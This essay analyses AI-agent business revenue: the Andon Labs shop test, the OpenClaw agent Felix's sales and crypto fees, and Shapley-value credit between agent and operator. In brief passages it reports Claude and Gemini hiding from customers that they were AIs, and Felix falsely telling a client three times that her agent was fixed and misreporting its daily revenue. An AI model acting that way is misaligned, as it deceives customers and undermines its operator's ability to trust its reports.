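All 15 businesses lost money, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least on advertising. The models completed all 12 paid orders, and Claude's customers all came through Google Ads. People who click on an advertisement for urgent funeral programmes probably want the product, so these sales are better evidence of ordinary demand than gifts to a famous bot. Claude and Gemini each once hid from customers that they were AIs, which makes novelty an even less likely explanation for the demand. However, one of the businesses was an AI Santa service, and some of its customers may have liked the idea of an AI Santa.

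Seventy-seven hours is very little time to build a business, and Andon Labs warns that five businesses per model are too few for a reliable ranking. The test still gives a useful comparison for larger sums in the news, because three of the strongest public models took in only $826 in total when they had to find paying customers without fame or a token. A longer test would be more informative if Andon Labs separated sales made before and after the press starts writing about the shops.

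### Human celebrities also live on attention

Human celebrities also earn money because people find them interesting, and nobody subtracts the value of fame from a singer's income. It can therefore seem unfair to subtract the value of novelty from an AI agent's income, which is just as real.

The difference is whether the income would recur. Hank and John Green, brothers who write books and make YouTube videos, have run a charity event called Project for Awesome since 2007. Good Good Good's *Hank & John Green raise $3.7M in 2025 'Project For Awesome'* shows that their audience was still giving 18 years later. The AI Village campaign raised 74% less in its second year. Many human celebrities fade just as quickly, and the AI figures come from only two campaigns. Still, an agent would need evidence like the Greens' long record to show that its income would recur.

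An agent could build a loyal audience too. If people kept paying for its jokes when thousands of other agents were telling jokes, they would be paying for that agent's work or personality, and its income would pass the recurrence test. Its success would still be weak evidence of what other agents could earn, just as the Greens' success doesn't mean that most people with a YouTube channel could raise $3.7 million.

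## Dividing one sum among agent, operator, audience and market

Felix is an OpenClaw agent that sells guides and tools for running OpenClaw agents. Nat Eliason, an author and hobby programmer whose posts about AI tools often go viral, put it in charge of a small company in early 2026 and told it to make $1 million without human employees. Within two months, reports credited it with sums from about $80,000 to $300,000. The public figures are good enough to separate Felix's sales from its crypto, but it is harder to decide how much of the sales to credit to Felix, Eliason or public curiosity about an AI in business.

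### Reconciling the published totals

Yang (2026), in *Full Tutorial*, reports that Felix made $14,718 in three weeks, starting with $1,000 from Eliason. On March 4, a host of the Bankless podcast episode *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026) read out a figure of almost $80,000 from Felix's public sales dashboard. Later in the episode, Eliason said Felix had made $75,000 in ordinary money and another $90,000 in ether.

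The largest total comes from Ultrathink, a newsletter by the consultancy Tenex. It lists $60,000 in card sales, $85,000 in ether and $150,000 in token value, which add up to $295,000. The token value, about half of the total, exists only on paper, and card sales make up a fifth.

OpenClaw Report, an unsigned website, counts about $195,000 and is probably wrong to treat a later figure of over $300,000 as a sign of faster growth. The later figure closely matches Ultrathink's total, which is high only because it includes the tokens. Ultrathink's numbers probably predate March 4, since its sales figure is lower than the one Eliason gave that day.

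In late March, Andrew Warner interviewed Felix by text for his newsletter, The Next New Thing. Felix gave a total of $177,417, which covers only product sales.

| Source | Sales | Ether | Tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, February 22 | $14,718 | Not given separately | Not given separately | $14,718, plus over $100,000 in crypto |
| Ultrathink, undated | $60,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 | $295,000 |
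| Bankless, March 4 | $75,000 | $90,000 | Left out | $165,000 |
| OpenClaw Report, March | $100,570 | $94,973 | Left out | About $195,000 |
| The Next New Thing, late March | $177,417 | Left out | Left out | $177,417 |

A news item from the crypto exchange MEXC puts the ether at 47.87 units, or about $1,984 each. Ether, like SOL, sells at close to its quoted price. Adding the ether to the late-March sales gives about $272,000, the best estimate of what the business had received by then. That is not far below the $295,000 headline, but nearly two-thirds of it is sales.

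Felix is an imperfect source for its own revenue, since it told Warner that it had reported the wrong daily figure three nights in a row. But its total fits the earlier dashboard figures, and the separate streams add up correctly.

By early March, Eliason had spent about $1,500 in total on Felix, including a computer. OpenClaw Report gives the $1,500 as a monthly cost, but the subscriptions, model calls and hosting that Eliason listed come to about $550 a month. Felix's revenue easily covered these running costs, not counting Eliason's time.

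### Where the ether and the tokens came from

When Eliason's posts about OpenClaw went viral, crypto users replied with tokens they had launched for him and urged him to claim the creator fees. He ignored the early ones, which were on the Solana blockchain. Then somebody other than Felix used a service called Bankr to launch a token for the agent, with the fees going to Eliason, and this time he accepted. He gave Felix its X account soon afterwards.

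OpenClaw Report attributes the token to the Solana community, but Zerion's *FELIX (FELIX)* lists a token of that name on Base, a blockchain where traders commonly pay in ether. That fits Eliason's account and would explain why the fees arrived in ether.

Video Highlight's *Full Tutorial*, a machine-written summary of Yang's interview, describes the fees in the most detail. It says Eliason's side receives 60% of the trading fees, and that he destroys half of the tokens that come in and sends the rest to Felix's wallet. If the fee was 1% of each trade, a 60% share worth $90,000 would require $15 million of trading. No published account traces each ether payment, so a few customers may have paid for products in crypto, but trading fees are the only large source anyone describes.

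These fees are real money, but it is unclear how much Felix's choices contributed to them. Felix's posts and sales probably helped keep speculators trading, but so did Eliason's interviews.

The $150,000 valuation of the tokens was much less reliable than that of the ether. CoinGecko's *FELIX*, which appears to describe the same token, shows a peak on February 26 and a fall of 98.3% by mid-September. The entire supply was then worth $107,177, less than Ultrathink had counted in one wallet. The tokens in that wallet were worth about $2,550 in September if Ultrathink had valued them at the peak price, or about $5,100 if it had used half that price.

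Selling them would also have been difficult. DexPaprika's *FELIX (FELIX)* lists the token's liquidity as about $65,000 on an unstated date. If half of that was in ether and other assets, all the holders together could have taken out only about $33,000. Eliason told Bankless that he held no FELIX and planned to leave Felix's tokens alone for the near future, so the realised value was apparently zero.

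### What Felix sold

Felix's figures for late March divide the sales into four streams.

| Stream | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Felix's own products on Claw Mart | $80,991 | 45.6% |
| Felix Craft, the guide and ready-made agent personas | $76,444 | 43.1% |
| Claw Mart's income as a marketplace | $19,512 | 11.0% |
| Polylogue, a document editor | $470 | 0.3% |

The guide, *How to Hire an AI*, costs $29 and explains how to set up an OpenClaw agent. Claw Mart is an online shop for "skills", which are text files of instructions that a buyer loads into an agent. Other sellers pay $20 a month plus 10% of each sale.

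In early March, the marketplace stream also included a service that built custom agents for businesses, at $2,000 plus $500 a month each. The service had made about $12,000 by late March, according to Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417*. If the dashboard still counted that money in the marketplace stream, only about $7,500 came from commissions and sellers' subscriptions, so Felix earned very little as a marketplace for other people's work. Nearly 90% of its revenue came from its own guide and files.

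Felix struggled most with the custom service, which was the closest thing to ordinary business work. Felix forgot what clients had asked for and promised things it did not do. Eliason paused the service and started sending new customers to a partner.

### Who bought, and when

OpenClaw Report argues that the customers were AI enthusiasts who had seen Eliason's viral posts and wanted an agent like his. Warner, for example, followed Felix on X, bought the guide when Felix advertised it, and later interviewed Eliason about the business. He told Eliason that the first version was "such a thin piece of work".

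But an enthusiast can also have a practical use for the product. Eliason told Bankless that most buyers give the guide to their own agents, as they would if they wanted those agents to work better. Felix had also built a business, which was relevant to the quality of its advice, just as a cookbook sells better if its author runs a good restaurant.

The timing suggests that publicity mattered a lot. Felix made about $700 a day in the three weeks before Yang's interview came out. Over roughly the next ten days, sales totaled about $65,000, or $6,500 a day. Eliason says the interview brought "a ton of attention" and some extraordinary sales days, after which Felix could not keep up with its email. The comparison is rough, because Yang may have recorded the interview days earlier and Claw Mart was new. Still, a ninefold rise in daily sales is much more than most small shops get from adding products.

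There is little information about sales after March. TrustMRR's *Felix Craft*, a page on a site that checks companies' revenue against their payment accounts, gives lifetime revenue of $209,265. TrustMRR last updated the page on October 20, 2026, but the lifetime figure could be older. A lifetime total should not fall, so by that date Felix had made at least $32,000 since late March, an average of at least $4,700 a month. It had made almost $4,700 a day in the three weeks or so before Warner's interview.

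TrustMRR also shows only one active subscription. Felix takes payments through three accounts, however, so other subscribers may not appear on that page.

### What Felix did and what Eliason did

On the day he opened Felix's X account, Eliason told the agent to make something overnight that it could sell without help. Felix decided to write a guide. It wrote the text, built the website and set up card payments, but needed some access keys that only Eliason could supply. Eliason says the guide brought in over $1,000 on its first day.

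Felix deserves credit for this work. Eliason has never read the guide, and he told Bankless that the idea was almost entirely the agent's. When buyers complained that it was shallow, he forwarded their comments, and Felix expanded it from 29 pages to 66. The agent also investigates software errors on its sites, handles most customer email with the help of another agent, and has published about 170 blog posts. When Eliason suggested buying a vending machine as a publicity stunt, Felix advised against it because the money, up to $10,000, would earn more in the existing business.

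Eliason had more influence over the later products. He told Mixergy that they usually begin when he notices a tool built for Felix could sell. He also reviews the agent's posts on X and changes or stops those that are silly or reveal private information. Ultrathink quotes him describing his role as "bumpers in a bowling alley", which suggests he only keeps the agent from going badly off course.

Felix describes a larger role for Eliason. It told Warner that Eliason approves or changes its plan every morning and that the strategy for reaching $1 million is largely his. This answer is weak evidence by itself, because Warner had asked where Eliason was exaggerating, and a language model will readily list faults when asked a question like that. But it fits what Eliason says about choosing products.

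The accounts of Eliason's working hours conflict. He told Bankless that he had a full-time job at a school and only checked in on Felix every hour or two. According to Video Highlight's summary, he worked on the project from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. The summary may misstate what he said, but even a short check every hour or two is fairly close supervision.

### Counterfactual credit

A contributor's *counterfactual credit* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that contributor. In an invented example, an agent and its operator earn $100,000 together, but the operator would have earned $40,000 alone and the agent $2,000. The agent's counterfactual credit is therefore $60,000, and the operator's is $98,000.

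The two credits add up to $158,000, but there is only $100,000 to divide. The extra $58,000 is the part that needed both the agent and the operator, and each credit includes all of it. Neither number is wrong, but a journalist who says that the agent "made" $60,000 should not also say that the operator made $98,000.

The answer also depends on what would have replaced the agent. If the operator could have hired a freelancer for $5,000 to do the same work equally well, losing the agent would have cost only the difference between the freelancer's fee and the agent's running costs. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to use an agent, but it assumes that customers would have bought just as much from a freelancer.

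### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a total among contributors without counting any of it twice. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Agent adds | Operator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, then operator | $2,000 | $98,000 |
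| Operator, then agent | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Average | $31,000 | $69,000 |

If v is what a group would earn, A is the agent and O is the operator, the agent's share is

½ × [v(A) + v(A and O) − v(O)] = ½ × ($2,000 + $100,000 − $40,000) = $31,000

Each contributor gets what they would have earned alone plus half of the $58,000 that they could earn only together. The shares always add up to the total, and a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

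The agent's $31,000 is a compromise between two figures drawn from the same facts. The agent brought in $60,000 if it is counted last, but only $2,000 if it is counted first.

The equal split of the joint part is also a convention. Another reasonable rule would divide the $100,000 in proportion to what each side could earn alone, which would give the agent 2/42, or about $4,800. Neither side could have produced the joint part without the other, so we cannot determine by arithmetic which rule is fairer.

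### Adding the audience changes the agent's share

The example so far takes the public's interest in AI sellers for granted. It could instead count as a third contributor. Suppose that the earnings would be as follows:

| What is present | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Agent, operator and public interest | $100,000 |
| Operator and public interest | $40,000 |
| Agent and public interest | $2,000 |
| Agent and operator | $40,000 |
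| Operator only | $30,000 |
| Agent only, or public interest only | $0 |

The agent, the operator and public interest can join in six orders. The agent adds nothing in the two orders where it joins first, $10,000 when it joins after the operator alone, $2,000 when it joins after public interest alone, and $60,000 in each of the two orders where it joins last. Its share is the average of these six amounts, $22,000. The share for public interest is also $22,000, and the operator's is $56,000.

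The agent's share has dropped from $31,000 to $22,000, although the agent did the same work and the customers paid the same amount. Someone can make the agent look more impressive by leaving out the audience, or less impressive by adding contributors, so a published share should list the contributors it counts.

Each added contributor also increases the number of guesses. Two contributors can form three groups, three can form seven, and four can form fifteen. Dividing a sum among agent, operator, audience and market therefore takes fifteen earnings figures, one for each group. Only the figure for all four together comes from what actually happened, so the other fourteen have to be estimated.

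### Estimating the shares for Felix

Eliason's earlier career is rare evidence of what an operator could earn alone. Every's *How Nat Eliason Made $200,000 in a Week Teaching AI* (2025) reports that, a year before Felix, he took in $200,000 from advance sales of a course on building apps with AI. That week's sales exceeded what Felix's four streams made in about two months. He had also made $600,000 from a course on Roam Research, a note-taking tool.

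Felix may still have contributed to the earnings. Teaching a course takes time, and Eliason had another job in 2026, so he might not have launched any product that spring without an agent to do the work. Felix's customers were also buying what a working agent had learned, which Eliason could hardly have sold without one. Without Felix, he could plausibly have earned anywhere from nothing to the full $177,417 or more.

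Felix could probably have earned very little without Eliason. Danjou's *An AI Agent Emailed Me* describes an agent called Elif whose operator gave it a small budget and a mission to build something useful. It wrote good sales emails, but a week after launch it had no customers. This is only one agent over a very short period, but Andon Labs' test of 15 businesses run by newer models supports the same conclusion, since they took in only $826 between them.

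If Felix would have earned nothing alone, its Shapley share is half of what Eliason could not have earned without it. Its share of the $177,417 is then between zero and about $89,000. The upper figure assumes that neither could have made a sale without the other, so the rule splits the money equally. A single figure from the middle of the range would be more precise than the evidence allows.

Better evidence could narrow the range. Eliason could launch two similar products on different dates chosen at random, one through Felix's account and one through his own. Testing a second agent with the same setup but an unknown operator would help measure the value of his audience. Until someone runs such tests, a report should give a range and state the assumption behind each end.

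### A share of the cause is not a share of the property

Even an exact Shapley value would not determine who owns the money, because an agent that caused 90% of a company's sales would still own none of the revenue. Eliason calls it Felix's money, but it belongs to a company he set up, and he says Felix cannot legally have its own bank account.

Blame also doesn't follow each party's share of the revenue. Felix told one paying client three times that it had fixed her agent, and each time the agent still did not work. The company would owe her a working product or a refund whether Felix's share of its revenue was 1% or 90%. Eliason's responsibility also depends on what he knew and what he could have prevented, which the Shapley value doesn't measure. For example, it can't show whether he should have let Felix email clients without a check.

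### An order for checking a new story

Starting with the simplest corrections saves work, because some headlines will not survive them. Here is how the steps apply to Ultrathink's $295,000:

1. **Strike out paper value.** Remove tokens that nobody has sold, or count only what a sale would bring in. For Felix this removes $150,000 and leaves $145,000.
2. **Strike out seed money and gifts.** Eliason's $1,000 does not seem to be in the total, and the published accounts mention no large gifts, so $145,000 remains. In Truth Terminal's case, this step would remove nearly everything.
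3. **Adjust for the market.** Subtract the gains that similar assets made over the same period. Felix's $85,000 in ether came mostly from trading fees, so the useful comparison is with fees on similar tokens launched in the same weeks. Without that comparison, the fees should stay on a separate line from the sales.
4. **Set limits on the operator's share.** Estimate the most and the least that the operator could have earned without the agent. With Eliason's record, the limits for the $60,000 in sales are nothing and all of it.
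5. **Set limits on the share due to novelty.** Compare sales during the publicity with sales after it. If $4,700 a month was Felix's normal rate, steady demand accounts for only about 5% of its sales up to late March. If the TrustMRR figure is out of date, the steady part could be much larger. The decline could also have other causes, such as competition from free guides.

A fair headline for the $295,000 would be that Felix and Eliason sold $60,000 of guides and tools, and that trading in a token a stranger launched brought in about $85,000 more.
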